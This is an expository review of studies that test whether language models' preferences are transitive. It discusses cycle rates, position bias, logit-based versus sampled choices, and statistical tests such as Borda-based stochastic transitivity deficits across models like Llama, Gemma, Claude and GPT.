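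For the same reason, the fact that no base model failed is not evidence that base models have rankings. In Song and colleagues' mixture model, all variation in the answers comes from changes of ranking. Chawla and colleagues later fitted mixtures of rankings to newer models, but also allowed for random noise in the answers.

The fine-tuned models do not show a clear trend with size either. Llama 3 8B Instruct failed more often than Llama 3 70B Instruct, which is consistent with a decline with scale. But it also failed more often than Llama 2 7B Chat, which is older and slightly smaller. If a model has to answer decisively to fail, failures could become more common as models stop answering at random, then rarer once they settle on one ranking. Five fine-tuned models are too few to test this, especially since one of them had most of the failures.

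The options also differ. Tversky chose his gambles to provoke cycles, and the expected values in his main set range only from $1.46 to $1.83. Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes vary much more, so a random triad usually contains easier choices. A model could rank those outcomes consistently but not Tversky's gambles.

The Llama study helps to separate the effects of training from those of size because it includes a base and a fine-tuned version of every model. The fine-tuned models failed the tests and the base models did not, while increasing the size of the base models tenfold did not change the number of failures. Choice frequencies for each model would show whether fine-tuning made preferences less transitive or only made the models decisive enough to fail.

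## Economic choices and preferences read from token probabilities

The Llama study estimated each choice probability from 20 sampled answers. For an open model, researchers can instead read the probability of each answer directly. The two methods can give very different cycle rates for the same model.

### Three ways to read a choice

Before it produces a token, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is

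P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ exp(u_j / τ),

where u_i is the token's logit, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens j. At a temperature of 1, the log odds of "A" against "B" are simply the difference between their logits.

Researchers can turn token probabilities into a choice by sampling answers and counting them, as Mazeika and colleagues did, or by taking the most probable answer, as Zhao and colleagues did by setting the temperature to zero. They can also record the log odds and average them over the two orders of the options.

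Suppose a model prefers x to y by 0.4 in log odds and has an additive position bias of 1.0 towards the first option. When x comes first, the log odds of choosing x are 1.4, a probability of 80%. When y comes first, they are −0.6, a probability of 35%. The most probable answer is "A", the first option, in both orders, so using only the most probable answer gives a tie. Averaging the log odds gives (1.4 − 0.6)/2 = 0.4 in favour of x, which recovers the preference exactly. If ten answers are sampled in each order, x wins a majority of the 20 about 70% of the time, y wins about 15% of the time, and they tie about 15% of the time.

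If the model also prefers y to a third option z, again by 0.4, it has a ranking, but all three options are nearly tied.

| Rule | Cycle rate for x, y and z |
|---|---|
| One sampled answer per pair, random order | 23% |
| Most probable answer, one random order | 25% |
| Most probable answer, both orders | 0% (three ties) |
| Ten sampled answers in each order | 3.5%, or 8% with ties broken at random |
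| Log odds averaged over both orders | 0% |

The 0% violation rate for the most probable answer in both orders is sensitive to the size of the gaps. If the gaps were 0.6 instead of 0.4, x would lead z by 1.2, which is more than the position bias. Then x would beat z, but x would tie with y and y with z. A study that counts inconsistent ties as violations would therefore find a rate of 100% for this triad instead of 0%, even though the preferences don't form a strict cycle.

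Averaged log odds avoid this problem because averaging cancels any bias that is the same in both orders of a pair, even if the bias varies from pair to pair. The rules disagree mainly about close pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency often matter least for recovering a ranking.

### Investment portfolios

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, is the most detailed study to measure transitivity from logits. Each prompt describes two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. For example, one might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The portfolios come from a grid of 170 combinations, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10%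 to 55%.

The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the next token should be a label. For the seven open models, the researchers added up the probabilities of all tokens that spell the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space. They then averaged the log odds over both orders.

They also tested five proprietary models. They read token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but sampled 25 answers per prompt from two Claude and two GPT-4o models in the transitivity test. They write that OpenAI's interface does not provide token probabilities, although *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that the interface supplies the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o. All 12 models answered without reasoning first.

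Buchanan and Foster prove that the formula for token probabilities is equivalent to a random utility model. Adding independent Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picking the token with the highest total gives exactly the same probabilities. Logits play the role of utilities in this model, but the proof holds for any logits, so it isn't evidence that a language model has coherent preferences. Each label has a single logit within a prompt, so the labels can't form a cycle there. Cycles can arise only across prompts, where a portfolio's value may depend on what it is compared with.

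The researchers scored only those of the study's 180 triads whose first two choices form a chain. This filter removes some transitive triads but no cycles, so random choices would violate transitivity in 50% of the scored triads, compared with 25% of all triads.

With the original wording, the open models had failure rates of 0% to 4.3%. This amounts to zero to about five cycles per model, or at most 3% of all 180 triads. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a failure rate of 1.3% and Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 14.3%. The paper's text incorrectly gives Qwen 3 8B's transitivity score of 95.7% as the lowest, though Claude 4.5 Haiku's was 85.7%.

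Haiku's failures may partly reflect sampling error, since 25 answers aren't always enough to identify the favoured option in a close pair. But the other Claude model and both GPT-4o models had no failures under the same rule, and Haiku's choices responded to differences in return about as strongly as GPT-4o's did.

The test was fairly easy. In a third of the pairs, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, and the open models always preferred it. Transitivity failures were so few that the rate could not fall much with size. Among the open models, the rank correlation between size and transitivity is only about 0.15. Gemma 4 31B had more failures than Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B.

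Fine-tuning changed the results about as much as the choice of model did. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have particular attitudes to risk. The original model had violated transitivity in 0.6% of scored triads. One copy had no violations, and the other had them in 5 of 120 triads (4.2%).

### Indecisive models with few cycles

The same study provides estimates of how decisive each open model is. Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's utility is

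V = μ − βR, with R = μ² + σ²,

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. The log odds of choosing one portfolio over another are then κ times the difference in utility. A model with a larger κ is more decisive. The estimates of κ run from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B, a nearly fortyfold difference.

These estimates let us calculate how often a model's answers would form a cycle if researchers sampled one answer per pair. Our example uses three portfolios with the same standard deviation and expected returns of 5%, 10% and 15%. According to the fitted formula, every model ranks them by return, but single answers could still form a cycle. The table shows how often this would happen, assuming no position bias, next to the failure rates that the study found from averaged log odds.

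| Model | κ | Calculated cycle rate, single answers | Failures in scored triads, averaged log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 25% | 0.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 22% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 17% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 12% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 7% | 4.3% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | almost 0% | 3.2% |

The two columns of percentages use different triads, so their values can't be compared directly, but the order of the models is almost reversed. Llama 3.1 8B would look random if judged by single answers, yet it is among the most transitive models by log odds. Gemma 4 would look perfectly transitive by single answers but is among the least transitive by log odds. Single answers would also suggest that violations fall with size, from 25% in the smaller Llama model to 17% in the larger, although both rank these three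 portfolios identically.

Reasoning before answering also raised κ in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, κ rose from 0.039 to 0.182, and for Qwen 3 8B from 0.31 to 0.61. They did not publish transitivity scores for the runs with reasoning, so it is unclear whether the models' rankings changed along with their decisiveness.

### Adding a worse third option

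Cycle rates come from choices between two options, but people often give models longer lists. If each option had a fixed utility, adding a third would not change the odds of choosing the first over the second. Economists call this condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Buchanan and Foster tested it by adding a portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than the other two. They averaged over list positions so that reordering the options would not count as a change in preference.

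Their score is 2 / (1 + exp|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the original two options. A score of 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 0.92, and Gemma 4 31B scored lowest, at 0.12. The proprietary models ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

These are large effects. A score of 0.30 corresponds to a change of about 1.7 in log odds, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 85–15. Gemma 4's score corresponds to about 2.7, which would turn 50–50 into 94–6. (The published scores are averages over many sets of portfolios, so these conversions are approximate.)

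However, the score penalizes decisive models, because their log odds are larger. Dividing the change by κ expresses it in units of utility, each worth one percentage point of return before the penalty for risk. The change is then about 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, so Gemma 4 is less affected despite having the worst published score. Scores also fell as κ rose in the fine-tuning experiments. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same attitude to risk but with target κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and the copies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, respectively.

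An added option can reverse a preference only if it changes the log odds by more than the original gap. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. They report the average score but not how often the third portfolio reversed a choice, which would test that conclusion more directly.

These results don't change the study's cycle rates, because the transitivity prompts never showed a third portfolio. But they give reason to doubt that a ranking measured from pairs will hold for close options on a longer list. They also don't show how transitivity would change if the researchers drew their triads from a different set of portfolios.

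### First tokens and written answers

Reading preferences from logits assumes that a model would choose its most probable label in a written answer. This assumption failed badly for some earlier models. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable label with the written answer in six instruction-tuned models. A model might assign its highest label probability to "C" but begin its response with "Sure" and then choose A. On survey questions, the mismatch rate reached 66% for Llama 2 7B and was as low as 13% for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, it was 51% for the 7B model, 35% for the 13B model and 13% for the 70B model. Refusals caused part of the mismatch. Telling models to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch but did not eliminate it.

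In the same experiment, Llama 2 70B was much more consistent than Llama 2 7B when judged by first tokens, but not when judged by written answers. Wang and colleagues asked each survey question ten times with the answer options in different orders and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if they are all the same. With the least restrictive prompt, the entropy of first-token answers fell from 1.19 for the 7B model to 0.62 for the 70B model, while the entropy of written answers hardly changed, going from 0.41 to 0.43. Refusals may explain some of this, because a small model that refuses every time counts as perfectly consistent.

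A similar problem could affect cycle rates as well as entropy. If the first token differs from the written answer more often in small models than in large ones, part of a decline in cycles with scale could come from better agreement between the two. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers were generally more accurate than first-token answers on MMLU.

One remedy is to supply the beginning of the response. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes reading token probabilities after a fixed phrase such as "My answer is", and restricting the model to tokens that are valid answers. Buchanan and Foster's phrase "I choose Option" works the same way. Most of the models they tested put at least 96% of the probability on valid labels, but Llama 3.1 8B put only 90% there and Llama 3.1 70B only 76%. For these two, the logits of "A" and "B" leave out some of what the model might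 have written.

Preferences are harder to read from token probabilities when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of its answer is an average over all the reasoning it might generate. For models that take both images and text, *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model gives a label immediately, which next-token scoring measures, from the probability that it writes out its reasoning and then gives that label, which free generation measures.

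Reading the logits after the model has reasoned doesn't solve this. Suppose a model argues for x in 60% of its attempts, and each time assigns 99% probability to the option it argued for. A researcher who reads the logits after one attempt will find a probability of 99% or 1% for x, although the model chooses x about 60% of the time. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that reasoning narrowed the answer distribution when models picked the better of two responses. The distribution's average standard deviation fell from 0.065 without reasoning to 0.002 after it for GPT-4o, and from 0.318 to 0.215 for Llama 3.1 8B.

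Researchers can also suppress the reasoning. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which uses the first token to detect boilerplate responses, inserts an empty thinking section and then reads the first token of the response. This makes the token's probability easy to measure, but that probability may not predict what the model chooses when it does reason. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a letter-only prompt when thinking is off and asks for "Answer: A" or "Answer: B" at the end when thinking is on. Because the prompts differ, comparing the two conditions would show the combined effect of the reasoning and the prompt.

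Many providers also withhold token probabilities, which were unavailable for Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 when *MORABLES* appeared. Researchers have to sample complete answers from such models, so indecision can again look like intransitivity.

### Trends under more than one rule

Two studies of models that judge other models' responses calculated violations from both written verdicts and token probabilities. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining a judge's answers across both orders of the responses. One uses the written verdicts and records conflicting ones as ties. The other adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and takes the most probable result. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* also combined either the two verdicts or their probabilities. The table gives its results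 for judgments made without reasoning.

| Study and model | Violations, verdicts | Violations, probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| *TrustJudge*, Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| *TrustJudge*, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| *TrustJudge*, Llama 3.1 70B | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| *TrustJudge*, GPT-4o | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| *Judgment Distribution*, Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 2.3% |
| *Judgment Distribution*, GPT-4o | 2.2% | 0.3% |

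*TrustJudge* counts sets of five responses with at least one violation, while the other study counts triads, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful. In *TrustJudge*, violations decline with model size under both rules. The change of rule shrinks the gap between the smallest and largest Llama models from 39 points to 13, but the largest still has about a quarter as many violations as the smallest.

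The other study has only two models, but it tests more cleanly whether indecision explains the violations. Without reasoning, its probability rule involves no random sampling, and combining both presentation orders cancels a constant position bias. Even an indecisive judge should then have no violations if it has one fixed ranking. Llama 3.1 8B still had several times as many violations as GPT-4o, so indecision can't explain the whole difference.

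Reasoning models may not fit the trend. *TrustJudge* also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. This version had more violations than the ordinary one. The rates were 64.0% against 37.0% with verdicts, and 18.5% against 8.5% with probabilities. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

Using only the winner of each comparison sometimes works better than using the judge's full probabilities. *Who can we trust?* (2026) fitted Bradley–Terry models both ways. The two methods should recover the same ranking when the probabilities are perfectly consistent, but using only the winners generally helped most with the judges that produced the most cycles. This suggests that the size of those judges' log odds was less reliable than the direction.

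*TrustJudge* recomputes a size trend under several rules, but for judgements of quality, and most of its violations involve ties. No study appears to have done this for preferences between outcomes, where Mazeika and colleagues found the decline with size. They did vary the temperature, but they compared fitted utilities, not cycle counts. The trend could be recomputed for their open models by reading the logits of "A" and "B" once in each order. This would take about 18,000 prompts per model, a tenth of the number of answers they sampled.

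## Twenty models that had to do the task they chose

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, but the answers had no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues (not the group behind *TrustJudge*) told models to carry out the option they picked, and also found fewer cycles in more capable models. They estimated each model's position bias as well, so we can check how much the decline depends on it.

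### Choosing a task and starting on it

The study covers 20 models from ten providers. Their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, range from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine always reasoned before answering, nine did not reason, and GPT 5.2 and GPT 5.4 used adaptive reasoning.

Two of the experiments produce cycle rates. In the first, the options were questions to answer. The researchers picked 180 questions from Quora, 20 in each of nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice. They also added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they let models write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that would elicit such texts. In the second, the options were work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations. The researchers used 20 tasks from each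 of nine economic sectors.

Each model saw two options in random order, gave the letter of its choice on the first line, and then answered the question or began the task. To save money, the researchers cut off the GDPval work after 300 tokens, but the models could not have known this in advance. A model that doesn't reason still makes its choice in a single token, before doing any of the work, but the changed prompt makes that choice less hypothetical.

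The researchers compared the first question in each category with the first question in every other category, the second with the second, and so on. This gives 20 groups of ten questions, each with 45 pairs and 120 triads, for a total of 900 pairs and 2,400 triads. The GDPval tasks form 20 groups of nine, with 720 pairs and 1,680 triads in total. Every pair within a group has an answer, and nobody selected pairs for being close, so this design avoids two of the uncertainties about *Utility Engineering*. It also has enough triads to measure a rate precisely, since a model that chose at random would usually have a rate within two percentage points of 25%.

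The grouping does make cycles less likely, because every triad mixes three categories and models almost always preferred the leisure question to any other. If the leisure question always won, none of the 36 triads containing it could be a cycle. A model that chose at random in all the other pairs would then have a cycle rate of 17.5%.

The models answered each pair only once, at a temperature of 1, so the study cannot count majority cycles and its cycle rates partly reflect indecision.

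### The trend under seven measures of capability

On the Quora questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate correlated at −0.67 with the Intelligence Index (rank correlation −0.65). If we treat the 20 models as independent, the 95% confidence interval is −0.86 to −0.32. Wang and colleagues plot the models' cycle rates but don't give the values in the text, so the correlations are the main numerical result.

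They describe the GDPval trend as similar. They also recalculated the correlations with six other measures:

| Measure | Models | Quora cycles | GDPval cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena rating, from users' votes on answers | 20 | −0.70 | −0.48 |
| LMArena rating, adjusted for style | 20 | −0.74 | −0.55 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 16 | −0.79 | −0.63 |
| GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | 15 | −0.82 | −0.63 |
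| Release date | 20 | −0.69 | −0.41 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Index | 20 | −0.64 | −0.62 |

All 12 correlations are negative, so the trend does not depend on the choice of index. We can't tell from these results which property of the models matters. On Quora, release date predicts the cycle rate about as well as the Intelligence Index does, and Wang and colleagues avoid calling any of these measures the cause.

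None of the seven measures is model size. Llama 3.3 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B but scores only two points higher on the Intelligence Index. The study therefore provides evidence that the violation rate falls with capability, but little evidence about whether it falls with scale.

More capable models also tended to have stronger preferences. Preference strength, measured as the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 50%, had a correlation with the Intelligence Index of 0.51 for Quora questions and 0.55 for GDPval tasks. As in the 2025 study, this greater decisiveness could account for part of the decline in cycles.

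The category-level correlations in the appendix are for strength, not cycles. With the six other measures, they range from 0.38 to 0.63 for Quora categories, compared with 0.55 to 0.84 for individual questions. For GDPval, they range from 0.47 to 0.68 for sectors and from 0.53 to 0.64 for tasks, so pooling made little difference there. Counting cycles among categories would also be useful, because each pair of categories has 20 answers in random orders, and the majority answer would depend much less on position than any single answer.

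### Position bias in Elo points

Wang and colleagues estimated position bias with the additive model from the dispute over order effects, which is a Bradley–Terry model with an added constant for position. They call this constant α and report it in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A positive α means a bias toward the first option.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Reasoning | α, Quora | α, GDPval |
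|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | no | −71 | 410 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | no | 483 | 964 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | no | −374 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | no | 114 | 161 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | no | −200 | 344 |
| Mistral Large | 23 | no | −244 | 716 |
| Grok 4.1 | 24 | always | 45 | 138 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | always | 95 | 346 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 27 | always | −165 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | no | −263 | −639 |
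| Qwen3.5 27B | 37 | always | −49 | 132 |
| o3 | 38 | always | −165 | −40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44 | no | −284 | 196 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46 | no | −34 | 320 |
| GPT 5.2 | 47 | adaptive | 17 | −71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | always | −101 | −19 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 50 | always | 104 | 179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | always | −162 | 34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 57 | adaptive | −62 | −78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | always | −64 | 16 |

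The largest bias is 964 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on GDPval. If two tasks had equal scores, the odds of this model choosing the first would be 10^(964/400), or 257 to one. A task with a 600-point lead would win 97% of the time without the bias, but only about 11% of the time if it were listed second for this model.

A model's bias can differ greatly between the two experiments. Mistral Large favoured the second question on Quora but strongly favoured the first task on GDPval, and DeepSeek V3's large bias on Quora disappeared on GDPval. The researchers suggest that the longer GDPval descriptions may amplify order effects. α therefore describes a model in only one experiment, and it is an average over pairs whose biases may vary.

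Wang and colleagues remove α when they calculate Elo scores and preference strength, but not when they calculate the cycle rate. They count cycles directly from the answers, with each pair presented in one random order. To see how much this can matter, suppose that a group of ten questions is spaced evenly over 600 Elo points, close to the typical gap between a model's favourite and least favourite Quora categories, and that the model follows the additive formula exactly. The last column doubles the spacing to represent stronger preferences.

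| Position bias (Elo) | Cycle rate, 600-point range | Cycle rate, 1,200-point range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 4% |
| 200 | 15% | 6% |
| 400 | 21% | 11% |
| 964 | 25% | 23% |

The ranking is the same in all eight cases. Bias alone can raise the cycle rate from 12% to what coin tosses would produce. Without any bias, doubling the strength of the preferences cuts the cycle rate to a third.

### Leaving out the most biased models

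To check the effect of position bias, Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose α was at least 200 points in either direction. At 200 points, a model choosing between equally attractive options takes its favoured position 76% of the time. The cutoff removed six models on Quora and seven on GDPval.

| Data | Models | Correlation | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
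| Quora, all models | 20 | −0.67 | −0.86 to −0.32 | −0.65 |
| Quora, less biased models | 14 | −0.60 (p = 0.02) | −0.86 to −0.10 | −0.43 (p = 0.13) |
| GDPval, less biased models | 13 | −0.25 (p = 0.42) | −0.70 to 0.35 | −0.22 (p = 0.48) |

The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For n models, z is approximately normally distributed with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For GDPval, r = −0.25 gives z = −0.255, and 13 models give a standard error of 0.316. The 95% interval for z is −0.875 to 0.364, which converts back to an interval for r of −0.70 to 0.35.

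That interval includes both zero and the full Quora correlation of −0.67. Even if the true correlation were −0.6, a sample of 13 models would produce a statistically significant result only about 60% of the time, so the filtered GDPval result neither confirms nor refutes a decline. The remaining models' index scores still range from 16 to 57, so a narrow range of capability did not weaken the correlation. Wang and colleagues suggest that weak models with strong position biases may have inflated the GDPval trend.

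The Quora trend holds up better, but the fall in the rank correlation is a reason for caution. A rank correlation gives less weight to extreme values, so a few models may account for much of the ordinary correlation. Llama 3.1 8B may be one of them, since it is the only remaining model with an index score below 19.

Filtering also discards a third of the models, and those that remain can still have biases of almost 200 points. Asking about every pair in both orders would address the bias more directly. Researchers could also keep all the models and use their fitted scores and biases to predict how many cycles each should produce. If weak models still had many more cycles than predicted, neither position bias nor indecision would be enough to explain them. The models' answers are public, so others could try the second check without running new experiments.

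### Are cycles caused by position bias incoherent?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative. They argue that intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function.

This is reasonable if we want to know how a model will behave. A user who asks a model to pick from a list gets the biased choice, and a dealer could exploit the bias for money. Suppose a model has A, favours whichever option is listed first, and will pay a small fee to swap. The dealer lists B before A, and the model pays to swap A for B. The dealer then lists A before B, and the model pays to swap back.

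But this money pump needs only two options. The model's preference between A and B reverses when their order is swapped, which violates what Zhao and colleagues call asymmetry. They were right to score this separately from transitivity. If Wang and colleagues reran their experiment with new random orders, a model with a strong order bias would produce cycles in different triads.

Removing position bias from preference strength but leaving it in the cycle rate is also inconsistent. The unfiltered rate better indicates how a model will choose when nobody controls the order of the options. But the claim that capable models have more coherent values depends on the cycles that would remain if order had no effect.

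### Reasoning as a confounder

None of the six models removed from the Quora analysis reasoned before answering, and of the seven removed from GDPval, only gpt-oss-120b did. Reasoning models make up most of the filtered samples, 11 of 14 on Quora and 10 of 13 on GDPval.

The models that reasoned, including the two adaptive ones, had an average position bias of 94 Elo points on Quora and 101 on GDPval, ignoring direction. The other models averaged 230 and 417. Given two equally attractive GDPval tasks, a model with a bias of 101 points would choose the one in its favoured position 64% of the time, and a model with a bias of 417 points would do so 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning may let a model consider both options more fully.

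The reasoning models also scored higher on the capability index, averaging 42 compared with 26. This is partly because the scores reflect each model's reasoning setting, and reasoning generally improves benchmark results. If reasoning also reduces position bias, the cycle rate will fall as the index rises even if nothing else about the models' preferences changes.

The published biases are consistent with this explanation. Across all 20 models, the size of the bias correlates with the Intelligence Index at −0.44 on Quora and −0.48 on GDPval. Among the nine models that don't reason, the correlations are only −0.26 and −0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a higher index score than six of these models but a larger GDPval bias than all but two of them. Nine models are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results show little sign that capability alone reduces bias.

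The reasoning models differ from the others in many ways, so the averages can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The closest pair is DeepSeek V3 and R1, since DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model. On Quora, R1's bias was 165 points, less than half of V3's 374. On GDPval, R1 had a small bias (55 points) and V3 had almost none (5 points).

Experiments that change the reasoning of a single model give better evidence. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to MMLU questions in each of the four positions and measured how much accuracy varied. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt shrank the gap between the best and worst positions in six of eight models. For Qwen3 235B, it fell from 12.1 percentage points to 2.7. The gap stayed the same for GPT-5.2 and grew from 1.6 to 3.4 points for DeepSeek V3.2, although that model's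 separate thinking mode reduced the bias. Model size had a less consistent effect. The smallest model had by far the largest average gap, but Qwen3 235B had a larger one than Qwen3 8B.

These results may not carry over to preferences. A model can work out the correct answer to an MMLU question whatever the order of the options. But a choice between two Quora questions or two work tasks has no correct answer, so a model that starts its reasoning with the first option may end up favouring it.

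Wang and colleagues separate reasoning from non-reasoning models when they analyze tedious tasks, but their cycle correlations combine the two groups. Counting cycles in the same models with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning drives the trend.

### Medical decisions and newer models

Wang and colleagues cite another study of revealed preferences, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), as finding only moderate coherence. For each medical case, a model could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the model estimated the probability of illness. The researchers then estimated which relative penalties for false positives, false negatives and deferrals best explained the model's decisions, and checked how often those decisions had the lowest expected penalty given the model's own probability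 estimates. They did not count cycles.

The share was 61% for Llama 4 Scout, 73% for DeepSeek R1, 75% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 82% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so more reasoning did not make GPT-5 more consistent. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the shares rose to between 85% and 100%. Many of the original mismatches may therefore reflect uncertainty about the probabilities, although adding the estimate also changed the costs the decisions implied. The results are compatible with low cycle rates, because a model with a transitive ranking of outcomes could still do badly on this test if it judged probabilities differently in the two prompts. A model could also do well by almost always deferring, as several did in some settings.

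No one appears to have published a cycle rate for a frontier model newer than those Wang and colleagues tested. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, came close by using the forced-choice prompt from *Utility Engineering* on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models chose between 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory between conversations. But Hung converted the choices into Thurstonian utilities, which cannot contain cycles, and compared these with results from four other ways of asking. Of the variance in preferences between models, 87.6% depended on the method and 12.4% was common to all five methods. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for this analysis.

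*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does calculate cycle probabilities, but for experimental checkpoints. It gets choice probabilities from next-token probabilities and calculates how often single answers would form a cycle, so weak preferences alone can produce a high rate.

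## Testing repeated choices against a single ranking

To distinguish weak preferences from the lack of a ranking, Chawla and colleagues asked each question many times and tested whether the choice rates could come from one ranking plus random noise. They rejected that explanation for nearly every combination of model and task, and proposed that each model switches among several rankings. Their test is stricter than a search for cycles, so a model can fail it and still have a ranking.

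### Seven models and four sets of items

The seven open-weight models range from OLMo 3 7B to Qwen 3.6 35B. Each compared 50 items from each of four sets:

- **Moral dilemmas:** Which of two pedestrians should a runaway car sacrifice? The items come from the Moral Machine, an experiment on self-driving cars, and combine a type of person, such as a child or an executive, with a crossing signal.
- **Jokes:** Which of two jokes is funnier?
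- **City populations:** Which of two US cities has more people? Neighbours on the list differ by at least 3,000 residents.
- **Half-lives:** Which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life?

The first two sets call for judgement and the last two have correct answers. The researchers expected the cities to be easy and the isotopes hard.

Each set of 50 items contains 19,600 triads. The researchers presented every pair to the models in four wordings and both orders, and collected several answers in each condition, though the paper does not state how many. They labeled the options with random letters instead of "A" and "B", and discarded answers that matched neither label. Reasoning models reasoned before answering.

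### Measuring the deficit

Chawla and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of strong stochastic transitivity:

1. For each pair, calculate the share of answers that favour each item.
2. Give each item a Borda count, which is its average share against the other 49 items.
3. Put each triad in order of Borda count, as i, j, k, and calculate its deficit, max(0, max(P(ij), P(jk)) − P(ik)).
4. Average the deficits over all triads.

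Suppose i beats j 80% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time. Strong transitivity then requires i to beat k at least 80% of the time, so if i beats k only 65% of the time, the deficit is 15 percentage points.

A perfectly transitive chooser would also show some deficit, because observed shares vary by chance. To estimate how much, the researchers fit a curve of win rate against the gap in Borda count. The curve must equal 50% at a gap of zero and never fall as the gap grows, but it can otherwise take any shape. They then simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve, with as many answers per pair as in the real data, and recalculate the average deficit in each. The p-value is the share of simulations with an average deficit at least as large as the real one. The excess is the real deficit minus the simulated average.

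This null model only approximates a single ranking with noise. Suppose a model always picks New York as the largest city and Los Angeles as the next largest, giving them Borda counts of 100% and 98%. Two mid-sized cities that the model can barely tell apart might also differ by two points, so the curve would assign both pairs the same win rate. A very small excess may therefore come from the approximation.

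### Deficits by model and task

The table shows the excess in percentage points. Each figure is the median of eight tests, one for each combination of wording and order.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
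| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 1.7 | not reported | 0.02 |

Every excess is statistically significant at the 5% level, including the 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on cities. With thousands of answers, the test can detect departures too small to matter. Even for the larger excesses, the average doesn't show how the violations are distributed. An excess of 2.4 points could mean that in 2.4% of triads the model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or that in every triad it chooses A over C slightly too rarely, without forming any cycles.

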